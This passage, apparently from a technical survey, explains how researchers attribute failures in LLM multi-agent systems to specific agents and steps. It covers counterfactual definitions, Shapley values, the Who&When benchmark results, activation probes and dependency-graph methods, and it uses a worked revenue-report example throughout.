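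A list of errors still doesn't show which one caused the failure. TRAIL's traces average 5.7 errors each, and some of those may not have affected the result. The impact rating helps rank them, but it is the annotator's judgement rather than an experimental finding.

### Why a failure type is not a cause

Suppose a developer labels the revenue run "missing or incomplete verification" because no agent checked the years. The analyst may have overlooked a date it could see, the harness may have removed the date, or the developer may never have told any agent to check the years. Each of these causes needs a different repair, but all three get the same label.

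One mistake can also cause several failures with different labels. If the planner leaves the year out of its instructions, the searcher may fail to ask for clarification and the analyst may fail to verify the figures. A count would include one misalignment failure and one verification failure, although a single change to the planner could prevent both.

Failure types also appear in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations and found incorrect verification in many successful runs:

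| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

For all three models, the gap between failed and successful runs was larger for incorrect verification than for any other mode. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because an agent that approves a wrong final answer has verified it incorrectly, whatever made the answer wrong. The gap therefore doesn't show that poor checking causes most failures. Better checking might have caught the mistake, or the agents might have been unable to find the right answer anyway. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to change the check and see whether the result changes.

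### Why frequencies differ between systems

MAST's overall percentages depend on which systems supplied the traces. Suppose verification problems account for 15% of failures in one system and 40% in another. If 80% of the dataset's failures come from the first system and 20% from the second, the overall figure is 20%. If those shares are reversed, it is 35%.

Systems differ in which failures they have and when those failures occur. Cemri and colleagues found that MetaGPT had far fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev on programming tasks with the same model, but more verification failures. In TraceElephant, the decisive steps came mostly early in the run for Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, but were spread throughout the run for Captain-Agent. Chen and colleagues attribute this spread to Captain-Agent building its team during the task, which creates more points where something can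 go wrong.

Some failures can't occur in certain designs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that keep their own private information and may work for different people. It argues that repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations don't arise in such teams, because MAST's definitions of them assume a process that all the agents share. Those three modes make up 20.7% of the failures in MAST's dataset. Private information also creates failures that MAST doesn't cover, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has the ability it needs.

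The way researchers set up the runs can also affect how often each type of error occurs. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the errors in TRAIL. Deshpande and colleagues had given their coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors, so it had more instructions to break.

A published list of failure types is still useful for deciding what to look for, but the developer of the revenue pipeline should label a random sample of that pipeline's failed runs to decide what to repair first. If a failure type appears in 25 of 100 sampled runs, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

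## What it means for one agent to have caused a failure

The label "missing or incomplete verification" doesn't show whether the searcher or the analyst was responsible for the wrong growth rate. Most definitions of responsibility start with the but-for test from law: would the run have succeeded without the mistake? In a chain of agents, the answer depends on what the other agents would have done if the mistake had been corrected, and researchers make different assumptions about that.

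### The earliest decisive error

Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. As before, $Z(\tau)$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If agent $i$ made a mistake at step $t$, let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that results from replacing the wrong action with a correct one. Then

$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = Z(\tau)\,\bigl[1 - Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr],$$

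which is 1 when the original run fails and the corrected one succeeds. In that case the mistake is decisive. When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest:

$$(i^*,t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t.$$

In the revenue run, the searcher fetched the figure for 2023 instead of 2024 at step 2. With the right figure, the analyst would have calculated 10% and the writer would have reported it, so the searcher's mistake is decisive. At step 3, the analyst missed the wrong year. That mistake is decisive too, because the run would have succeeded if the analyst had noticed the year and asked for the right figure. The searcher gets the blame only because its mistake came first.

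The definition is less clear about the steps after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this repairs every later mistake too, so correcting the first mistake in a run always makes the run succeed. The first mistake is therefore always decisive, even if it was harmless. Suppose the planner misspelt the company's name at step 1 and the searcher found the right company anyway. Correcting the spelling and everything after it would produce a correct report, so the planner would be responsible for the wrong growth rate.

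The definition is more useful if later agents respond to the correction as they normally would. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai et al., 2026) restates it this way, and *DeFA* (2026), another attribution method, also lets the run continue from the corrected state. Correcting the planner's spelling then changes nothing, because the searcher still fetches the wrong year.

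Researchers can also keep the later steps as the trace recorded them. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) compares this kind of repair with one that regenerates the later steps, using agents that answer questions through a series of searches. It warns that the two repairs can point to different steps. If every later message in the revenue run stayed the same, the report would still give 37.5% whatever the searcher had found. Only the writer's step could then be decisive, although the writer just reported the number it received.

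### The point of no return

Chen and colleagues look for the moment when the run was lost. Let $\tau_{\le t}$ be the run up to and including step $t$, and let $F(\tau_{\le t})$ be all the feasible ways in which it could continue. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, the failure step is

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau_{\le t}\oplus\tau') = 1 \text{ for every } \tau'\in F(\tau_{\le t})\,\},$$

where $\oplus$ joins the two parts of the run. This is the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails, and the agent that acted at that step is responsible.

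After step 2 of the revenue run, failure could still have been avoided. The analyst could see that one figure came from 2023 and could have sent the searcher back. After step 3, the writer had only the sentence "Revenue grew by 37.5%". If the writer couldn't open the company's accounts, the run could no longer produce a correct report, and the analyst is responsible. Otherwise, failure became inevitable only at step 4, and the writer is responsible.

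If a correction has to be something the agent could have done, the step that meets Zhang and colleagues' definition is never later than the step that meets Chen and colleagues'. This is because if a correction at step $t$ saves the run, failure was not inevitable before step $t$.

The weak point of the second definition is the word "feasible". A language model's output varies, so there is nearly always a small chance that a later agent will happen to catch the mistake. On a strict reading, then, few runs are lost before their last step. Chen and colleagues explain their definition more narrowly than their formula suggests. They treat an early mistake as recoverable when a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch it. For example, if one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later, they blame the verifier.

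For the revenue run, the formula and the explanation can give different answers. If nobody told the analyst to check the years, the analyst is still at fault under the formula because it could have caught the error. Under the explanation, the searcher is at fault because no later agent had the job of catching it.

| Rule | Agent responsible for the wrong-year report |
|---|---|
| Correct one mistake and all later ones, and take the earliest that works | Searcher, or the planner if it made a harmless slip |
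| Correct one mistake, let later agents respond, and take the earliest that works | Searcher |
| Correct one mistake and keep all later messages | Writer |
| Find the first step after which no continuation succeeds | Analyst, if the writer sees only the growth rate |
| The same, but count only checks that an agent had the job of making | Analyst if told to check the years, otherwise the searcher |

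### Errors that only sometimes cause failure

These definitions treat the result of a correction as certain. In practice, a corrected run can still fail, and an uncorrected one can recover. The philosopher David Lewis dealt with chance by comparing probabilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains: one event depends on another if it would have been much less likely without it. For agents, the effect of an error at step $t$ is the drop in the probability of failure when someone corrects it:

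$$E_t = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{error kept}) - P(\text{failure} \mid \text{error corrected}).$$

The steps before $t$ stay the same in both cases, and the later steps run again. Estimating the two probabilities takes repeated replays.

In the revenue pipeline, the analyst succeeds 95% of the time with the right figures and gets wrong ones corrected 10% of the time. The writer succeeds 97% of the time with a correct analysis. Suppose the writer never repairs a wrong analysis. With the wrong year's figure, the chance of failure is $1 - 0.10 \times 0.97$, or 90%, and with the right one it is $1 - 0.95 \times 0.97$, or 8%. The searcher's error therefore raises the chance of failure by 82 percentage points.

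The analyst's oversight has an even larger effect. Once the analyst has passed on 37.5%, failure is certain. If it had got the figure corrected and calculated 10%, only the writer's 3% risk would have remained, so the effect is 97 percentage points. Under a rule that assigns blame to the error with the largest effect, the analyst would be at fault. Such a rule tends to put the blame on late errors instead of the earlier ones that led to them, because fewer chances of recovery remain after a late error.

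The comparison should also be with reruns that keep the step's original action, because comparing with the recorded run can make a step that had no influence look responsible. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) simulated a chain of four steps: a retrieval, a tool call that acted on the retrieved value correctly 90% of the time, and two steps that did not affect the outcome. One of the irrelevant steps came before the retrieval, so choosing its action again meant that the retrieval ran again too. This lowered the expected score by 0.50 compared with the recorded run, as much as repeating the retrieval itself. Compared with reruns that keep the original action, the drop is 0.45 for the retrieval, 0.05 for the tool call and zero for the other two steps.

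Mahale's own solution reuses the recorded run's random draws in the later steps. This also gives the irrelevant steps an effect of zero, but in about one run in ten the retrieval's effect is zero too, because its direct influence on the outcome and its influence through the tool call cancel out. So an effect of zero in a single run doesn't prove that a step was harmless.

Mahale also compared two rules for choosing the responsible step in 60 simulated runs. The first, from Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), selects the last step at which deciding again could still change the result, which was the tool call in every run. The second selects the step with the largest effect when the later random draws stay the same, which was the retrieval in 52 runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible, since the first rule finds where the outcome became inevitable and the second finds whose action made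 the difference. Anyone who reports a responsible step should therefore also report the rule used to choose it.

### Two errors that are each enough

Suppose that the searcher fetches the wrong year and the analyst also uses the wrong formula, dividing the increase in revenue by the later figure instead of the earlier one. With the same revenue figures as before, the report would give these growth rates:

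| | Right formula | Wrong formula |
|---|---|---|
| Right year | 10% | 9.1% |
| Wrong year | 37.5% | 27.3% |

Only the top-left result is correct. Repairing the year alone gives 9.1%, and repairing the formula alone gives 37.5%, so $\Delta$ is zero for both mistakes. The run therefore has no decisive error, even though it contains two plain ones. The clause about making later actions correct would avoid this result, because repairing the search would then repair the formula as well. But the searcher would then get all the blame, although the analyst's formula was wrong too.

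When no single correction makes the run succeed, *DCFA* (2026) instead defines the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. If the grader only passes or fails the report, neither correction reduces the failure, so they tie. If the grader measures the distance from 10%, the original report is off by 17.3 percentage points, repairing the year reduces this to 0.9, and repairing the formula increases it to 27.5. A developer who followed this rule would also blame only the searcher, and would leave in place a formula that gives wrong answers in other runs.

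Philosophers call this situation overdetermination. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the example of arsonists who each drop a match when one match is enough to start the fire. None of them passes the but-for test, yet each is a cause of the fire.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, let the test assume a suitable contingency, such as that the other arsonist did nothing. If the analyst had used the right formula, the result would have depended on the searcher's year, so the searcher's error is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the analyst's. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, is stricter and lets the test hold other events fixed only as they actually happened. On that definition, the two errors together are the cause, and each is part of it but not a cause by itself. This fits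 the developer's situation best, because the report will stay wrong until both errors are repaired.

The but-for test also fails in what philosophers call preemption, where one cause produces the effect before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so Suzy's throw fails the test even though it caused the break.

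Agents can fail in the same way. Suppose the analyst's formula is right but the report template has a bug that prints any growth rate below 15% as "not available". The searcher's mistake produces 37.5%, so the bug has no effect. With the right year, the rate would have been 10%, the bug would have hidden it, and the report would have failed anyway. The searcher's mistake is therefore not a decisive error, although it produced the wrong number.

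Under Halpern's definition, we correct the year while keeping the bug inactive, as it was in the actual run. The report is then right, so the searcher's mistake is the cause. The bug did not contribute to this failure, but the developer still has to fix it before the pipeline can report a rate of 10%. The faults that explain a failure can therefore differ from those a developer must fix to prevent the next one.

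### Sharing responsibility between errors

The Shapley value, from the mathematics of cooperative games, divides responsibility instead of assigning it all to one error. It corrects the errors one after another, records how much each correction improves the chance of success, and averages over every possible order. For the wrong year and the wrong formula, there are two orders:

| Order of correction | Gain from correcting the year | Gain from correcting the formula |
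|---|---|---|
| Year first | 0 | 1 |
| Formula first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In general, let $N$ be the set of $n$ errors and $v(S)$ the probability of success after correcting the errors in the set $S$. The share of error $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the errors in $S$ come before $i$. The shares add up to the total gain from correcting every error.

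In the original wrong-year run, where the analyst's formula was right, the failure required both the searcher's mistake and the analyst's oversight, so correcting either one would have prevented it. Adding their separate effects would give 2, which counts the same prevented failure twice, while the Shapley value again gives each a half. Shah tested this kind of case in a simulation with a known answer, where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.455 each.

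Equal shares therefore don't show whether a developer needs to make one repair or two. Chockler and Halpern's measure in *Responsibility and Blame* distinguishes these cases. It sets an error's degree of responsibility at $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on that error. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters have to switch before the result depends on any single vote, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

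| | Wrong year, and analyst overlooks it | Wrong year and wrong formula |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs needed | Either one | Both |
| Decisive errors | Both | Neither |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility of each | 1 | 1/2 |

*AUDITA* (2026), a method for investigating incidents involving several agents, uses these degrees and notes that they are not shares and need not add up to one.

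Shapley values take many reruns to calculate. A run with $n$ errors has $2^n$ possible sets of corrections, and each set needs several reruns because the outcome varies. Six errors, about the average for a trace in TRAIL, give 64 sets, or 1,280 reruns if each set is rerun 20 times. Twenty errors give more than a million sets. Researchers can instead sample some of the orders in which the errors could be corrected, as Shah does, but this adds uncertainty to the shares.

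The result also depends on what counts as a correction. In the example with two errors, correcting the analyst meant repairing only its formula. If it also meant making the analyst check the years and ask for the right figure, correcting the analyst would save the run whatever the searcher had done. Correcting only the searcher would still leave the wrong formula. The analyst's share would therefore rise from a half to 1, and the searcher's would fall to zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that, when agents are removed, a list of which ones stay and go does not fully define what the calculation measures. A developer who publishes Shapley values should therefore describe each correction.

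*Who Gets the Reward &amp; Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) rejects Shapley values for failed runs. A failed run earns no reward, so the agents' shares must add up to zero, which blurs responsibility and can penalise an agent that tried to repair the damage. The paper instead looks for the first harmful message. Its objection applies to dividing the reward a run earned. It is much weaker against dividing the gain from corrections, where an agent that made no mistake gets nothing and the shares in the revenue example add up to 1.

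### Making an error, missing it and designing for it

A counterfactual test can't distinguish between three ways of being responsible for a failure. One agent can introduce an error, another agent assigned to check for errors can miss it, and a developer can design a system in which nobody is likely to catch it. The test can't separate these because changing any one of them might have prevented the failure.

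The searcher introduced the error in the revenue run. The analyst failed to perform a check only if the developer had told it to compare the years and it could see them. If the developer never assigned that check to any agent, the design was at fault.

Chockler and Halpern capture this distinction by separating responsibility from blame. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient can be fully responsible for the death, but may not be to blame if they did not know, and had no reason to know, that the drug was dangerous for that patient. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the person should have expected before acting, given what they knew or ought to have known. Judging an AI agent's blame requires a record of its full inputs.

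The definitions by Zhang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues can't identify a design fault, because they always attribute a failure to an agent and a step, and the developer wrote the instructions before the run began. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when a defect comes from shared data, a gap in checking or a decision by the software that controls the agents, naming the agent that touched it first or last leads to the wrong repair. That agent may have behaved correctly given its inputs and duties. A missing check can also harm many runs through different agents. If the searcher fetches the wrong year in one run and the wrong currency in the next, and the planner omits the company's name in a third, attributing each failure separately will name two agents without revealing that nobody checks the figures.

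### One label or several

A single label gives a developer a place to start. Many mistakes in a failed trace only carry an earlier error forward, and Liao and colleagues argue that identifying the decisive error helps with debugging and targeted repairs. A single label also makes attribution methods easy to score, because each answer either matches the label or doesn't.

Choosing one label often requires rules that are not part of the definition. When any of several corrections would have saved the run, Liao and colleagues use additional principles to choose, for example, between the agent that wrote a bad plan and the agent that carried it out. The experts who labelled runs for Zhang and colleagues often found mistakes by several agents and had to select the most severe one, although severity is not part of the formula.

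In and colleagues found that their three experts often disagreed about which steps were faulty, and they argue for keeping several labels, each with a reason. They represent the labels as a set of pairs $(t_k, r_k)$, in which $r_k$ explains why step $t_k$ led to the failure. Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what the agents should have done. In one example, an analyst who expected a web search blames a different step from one who also considers writing code a reasonable start. In and colleagues rank the steps by the share of experts who marked them, so that developers can begin with the steps that every expert marked. But agreement does not measure causal effect, and three experts can all overlook the same hidden error.

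Some runs also contain several attempts. *DoVer* (2025) describes a run with four attempts, each starting from a new plan. In the first, the agents tried to find a web page by scrolling, and in the second they used a calendar. Each attempt can have its own decisive error, so a single label for the whole run is ambiguous.

Insisting on a single cause can be especially harmful when a system learns from its failures. *CARE* (2026) describes customer-service agents whose failures are used in later training. When tests can't isolate the cause of a failure, the system keeps the label "multi-cause" or "unknown" so that it doesn't train the model to work around a broken tool or a badly calibrated judge.

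The case for several labels is stronger when the labels are used for repairs. A single label is enough when only one mistake could have changed the result, but the ordinary wrong-year run already has two such mistakes. A useful record of that run would list the searcher's wrong figure, the analyst's failure to react to it and, if nobody had the job of checking the years, the gap in the instructions. A benchmark that needs one answer can still use a published rule to pick it from the list, for example by taking the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run.

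## Finding the faulty step by reading the trace

The way to attribute a failure with the least compute is to give the trace to a language model and ask which step went wrong. This method doesn't rerun the task with that step corrected, so the answer is only a judgement about what a correction would have done. Researchers check such judgements against labels from human experts, most often those in Who&When, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published with their definition of a decisive error.

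### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Captain-Agent built 126 of the systems, each for a single task, and each supplied one run. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One. The tasks are real-world questions, many requiring web searches. Captain-Agent's runs have at most 10 steps and average 8.7. Magentic-One's have up to 130 steps and, according to *DCFA*, average 51.6.

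Three experts first divided the runs in Who&When among themselves. For each run, they named one agent and one step, explained the mistake and noted whether they were certain. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and discussed those until everyone agreed. Each expert then checked another's work. They spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. For some runs, they had to revisit websites to see whether a page lacked the necessary information or the agent had overlooked it. Only one expert labelled each run at first, so Who&When doesn't show how often experts would independently choose the same step.

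### Three ways to question a model

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods. In the simplest, they gave the model the whole trace at once and asked for the responsible agent and step. In the step-by-step method, they revealed the trace one step at a time, asked whether the latest step contained a mistake, and stopped at the first yes. In binary search, they asked which half of the trace contained the mistake, then repeated the question on the chosen half until one step remained. A trace of 50 steps takes about six questions.

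Each method has a weakness. A model working step by step might stop at a harmless slip, such as the planner's misspelling of the company's name, and never reach the decisive error. Binary search can't recover if the model chooses the wrong half. A model that reads the whole trace at once has all the evidence but may miss a detail if the trace is long.

Zhang and colleagues obtained these results with GPT-4o as the reader. The first figure in each cell is the accuracy when the model also received the correct answer to the task, and the second is without it.

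| Method | Agent, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, short traces | Step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole trace at once | 54.3% / 51.1% | 55.2% / 53.4% | 12.5% / 13.5% | 5.3% / 3.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% / 26.0% | 34.5% / 32.8% | 25.5% / 15.3% | 7.0% / 8.8% |
| Binary search | 44.1% / 30.1% | 51.7% / 36.2% | 24.0% / 16.6% | 6.9% / 6.9% |

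Reading the whole trace at once was the best way to identify the agent at fault, while going step by step was usually the best way to find the faulty step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that identifying the agent requires an overview of all the agents' behaviour, and that finding the step requires close attention to one passage at a time. But when the methods weren't given the correct answer to the task, none of them beat random guessing at finding the step on short traces.

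The ranking on long traces is very uncertain because the best method there found the right step in only five runs (8.8%) and the worst in two (3.5%). Reading the whole trace produced the paper's headline accuracy of 53.5% for agents, while going step by step produced the 14.2% for steps. Both figures are averages over all four settings.

### Longer traces and near misses

Zhang and colleagues divided the Magentic-One runs into five groups by length. Accuracy fell as the traces grew longer, especially for the exact step, and was close to zero for all three methods on traces of 93 to 130 steps. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because a random guess is right 10% of the time on a trace of 10 steps but only 1% of the time on a trace of 100. Each group contains only about a dozen runs, so the accuracy figures are rough.

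A developer may not need the exact step if the answer is close enough to show where to look. When Zhang and colleagues counted any answer within five steps of the labeled step as correct, reading the whole trace scored 43% on the long traces and going step by step scored 34%. These scores are less impressive than they look because a window of five steps on either side covers 11 steps, about a third of a trace of median length (32 steps).

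Zhang and colleagues also combined two methods. GPT-4o first read the whole trace to name the agent at fault, then went through that agent's steps one by one. Step accuracy on the long traces rose from 7.9% with the ordinary step-by-step method to 12.3%. The combination used about 149,000 tokens per run, nearly nine times as many as reading the trace once.

### Totals over many runs

The methods did better at identifying which agent caused the most failures overall. In the Magentic-One runs, all three correctly ranked WebSurfer, the agent that operates a web browser, first. Two of the three also identified the top two agents correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that totals over many runs are a better basis for improving a system than verdicts on single runs.

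The total number of failures attributed to each agent can be right even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because the wrong verdicts may be spread across several agents. Suppose that in 100 failed runs of the revenue pipeline, the searcher caused 60 failures, the analyst 30 and the writer 10, and that a method names the right agent 55% of the time.

| Agent | True number of failures | Wrong verdicts spread evenly | Wrong verdicts mostly blame the writer |
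|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Searcher | 60 | 39 | 33 |
| Analyst | 30 | 27 | 16.5 |
| Writer | 10 | 19 | 46 |

When the method's mistakes are spread evenly across agents, the ranking is right but the differences shrink, and the planner gets blamed for 15 failures it didn't cause. In the last column, whenever the method misattributes another agent's failure, it blames the writer. This puts the writer first in the ranking, and more runs wouldn't correct it. Before relying on totals, a developer should label a sample of runs by hand to see which agents the method wrongly blames.

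One system with a few agents is also an easy test. Finding which agent most often causes failures is much easier than estimating each agent's share of them.

### Newer models

Newer models are clearly better at this task. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, reported scores for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026:

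| Model | Agent, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, short traces | Step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 57.1% | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 67.9% | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 67.9% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 82.1% | 50.8% | 35.7% |

Zheng and colleagues appear to have used the step-by-step method, because the scores they give for smaller models in the same comparison match their step-by-step results elsewhere. With that method, GPT-4o had reached at most 25.5% on short traces and 8.8% on long ones.

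Judging by the percentages, the test used about 63 short traces and 28 long ones, roughly half of the benchmark. If so, the best score on short traces is 33 out of 63, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 64%, and the best on long traces is 11 out of 28, with an interval from 24% to 58%. Both intervals lie well above GPT-4o's scores, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking of the new models is much less certain, because the best model got only four more long traces right than the worst. Zheng and colleagues also report that their long traces average 29 steps, compared with 51.6 for the full set, so their sample may leave out some of the hardest runs.

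They report that, with the same method, the commercial models found the right step in 25.0% to 39.3% of long traces, while the best of the seven small open models found it in 10.7%. These figures suggest a larger gap than they describe when they call the commercial models only modestly better.

*DeFA*, also from October, used all 184 runs and three other 2026 models: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The ranges below cover these three models.

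| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 62–63% | 15–18% | 46–47% |
| Step by step | 41–47% | 22–27% | 41–42% |
| Binary search | 55–64% | 32–38% | 45–50% |
| DeFA's own method | 69–72% | 49–53% | 55–57% |

With the largest sample, the top score of 52.7% has a margin of error of about seven points. A better model may help as much as a better method. Using the simple step-by-step method, GPT-5.6 Terra would find the right step in 47% of the 184 runs if it did as well on the rest of the benchmark as on the part tested.

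The last column shows that when the models read the whole trace at once, about 30% of their answers were wrong by exactly one step. An instruction and the action that follows it are often next to each other in a trace, so the models may have picked one where the experts picked the other. Mistakes in counting steps could have the same effect. In either case, the low score for the exact step understates how well the models diagnosed the failure.

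### Reading a model's internal activations

A model may pick up more information from a trace than its answer includes. As the model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Zheng and colleagues tested whether these activations contain information about the faulty step beyond what the model's answer gives.

They used seven small open models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. For each step in a trace, they recorded the activations at the step's last token. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish faulty steps from all the others. The probe gives each step a score

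$$s(x) = w^{\top}\hat{x} + b,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the list of activations after standardisation, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The step with the highest score is the prediction. The language model itself stays unchanged.

The probes did much better than the models' own answers:

| Method | Step accuracy, short traces | Step accuracy, long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three prompts for each model | 11–24% | 4–18% |
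| Probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |

The ranges cover the seven models and come from the paper's results table, where a few figures differ from those in the text. Zheng and colleagues call the difference between the first two rows a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

That name implies more than the experiment establishes. The probes were trained on labelled Who&When runs, while the prompted models received no such training. A probe could learn patterns in the benchmark, such as labelled steps tending to come early or belong to a certain agent, without detecting the mistake. A classifier given only each step's position and the agent's name would be a useful control. If it scored nearly as well as the probes, the activations would add little.

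Zheng and colleagues also trained separate probes at two places in every layer. If they chose the best place by its score on the test runs, the reported accuracy is too high, especially with only 28 long traces.

Their second method, grafting, is meant to bring the hidden information into the model's answer. It works on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on at each point. Some heads, called locators, attend most to the faulty step when the model is about to answer. Others, called writers, strongly influence which step number the model gives.

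Zheng and colleagues use labelled runs to find up to five locators, and the model's usual answers to find up to five writers. On a new trace, each locator votes for the step that receives most of its attention. The researchers then push the output $z_i$ of each writer towards the winning step's number:

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \beta\,\frac{\lVert z_{\text{last}}\rVert}{\lVert v_i\rVert}\,v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction that makes the model more likely to give that number, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the push. The fraction scales the push to the size of the heads' combined output, $z_{\text{last}}$.

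Grafting beat the best prompt for every model on both kinds of trace, though it usually fell short of the probe. It needs labels to choose the locators, but not to handle a new trace. The gain doesn't prove that the model had a correct answer it failed to express, because a strong enough push makes the model repeat the locators' vote. In that case, a developer could read the vote directly and ignore the model's answer.

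*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) removes the need for step labels. Its method compares each step's internal signals with a reference built from unlabelled failed runs, then uses attention to trace signs of trouble late in a run back to an earlier step. All these techniques require access to a model's internals, which companies don't usually give for their leading models. The best probe scored 48% on short traces and 29% on long ones, no better than asking the strongest commercial models to find the faulty step.

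### Following the links between steps

A mistake and its visible result may be many steps apart, with unrelated work between them. *DeFA* gives an example from Who&When in which agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. At step 12, WebSurfer fetched a correct ranking. At step 16, another agent left out the tenth film and used the eleventh, so at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. Following the links between these steps shows that the agent at step 16 misread a correct ranking.

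Several methods therefore map which steps depend on which before they look for the mistake. The error-propagation method by Liao and colleagues has five stages. In the revenue run, they would work roughly like this:

1. **Find where the failure becomes visible.** The method works out what a correct result needs from the user's request alone, then looks for the final answer in the last five steps. Here, it finds the writer's report at step 4.
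2. **Map the dependencies.** A language model divides the run into subtasks and links each step to the later steps that use its information. The searcher's figures lead to the analyst's calculation, which leads to the report.
3. **Trace the error.** The method follows the links back from the report, then reads forward and notes where an error enters, spreads, changes or disappears. The wrong year enters at step 2 and spreads through steps 3 and 4. The method separately looks for loops, in which agents keep trying to solve the same problem without progress.
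4. **Choose candidates.** It keeps up to two suspects from the chain of dependencies and up to two from the loops. Step 2 would be the main suspect here.
5. **Compare corrections.** A language model judges whether repairing each suspect would have saved the run. With the right year, the analyst would have calculated 10%, so the method names the searcher at step 2.

In the last stage, the model predicts how the corrected run would have gone, without rerunning it. If the model wrongly predicts that a later agent would have noticed the mistake anyway, the method can reject the step that was actually at fault.

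Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o without giving it the correct answers. Their results, with some parts of the method removed, were:

| Version | Step accuracy, short traces | Step accuracy, long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| No loops | 33.3% | 31.0% |
| No chain of dependencies | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Model chooses suspects directly | 29.4% | 19.0% |
| Best earlier method | 45.6% | 29.3% |

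The full method is far ahead of GPT-4o's original scores, but its lead over the best earlier method on long traces is only two runs. The comparison between versions is also not quite fair, because the full method considers up to four suspects, while the versions with only loops or only dependencies consider two. Some of the loss could come from the shorter list. *DeFA* gives cleaner evidence for its own method, because removing the links through which errors spread lowered step accuracy even when the list of suspects stayed the same.

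Liao and colleagues' method did worse with newer models. It found the faulty step in about 40% of short traces with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7, compared with 50% with GPT-4o, possibly because the researchers tuned their instructions to GPT-4o. If they also refined their rules for choosing between suspected steps on the same 184 runs, those rules may partly reflect the annotators' preferences, and the method could do worse on other runs.

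Building and checking a graph also takes time. *DCFA* first uses a graph of the whole run to choose a suspect step, then examines the steps around it using hypothetical corrections. On Who&When, the second part raised step accuracy from 30.1% to 32.7%, or about five more runs out of 184, and increased the average time per run from 32 seconds to 300.

A model may not be the best tool for finding the links between steps. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained an attribution model on graphs that connect each step to the next. When they replaced these connections with dependencies that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had inferred, the results didn't consistently improve, and step accuracy fell by about six points on both coding and mathematics tasks. They suggest that some of the inferred links were wrong or too broad.

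*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) finds the links with fixed rules instead. It looks for places where one agent hands work to another, and for numbers, names or passages that recur in later steps. It then selects the steps connected to the final result, replaces repeated text with references and adds a short outline of the whole run. A language model reads this material in a single call.

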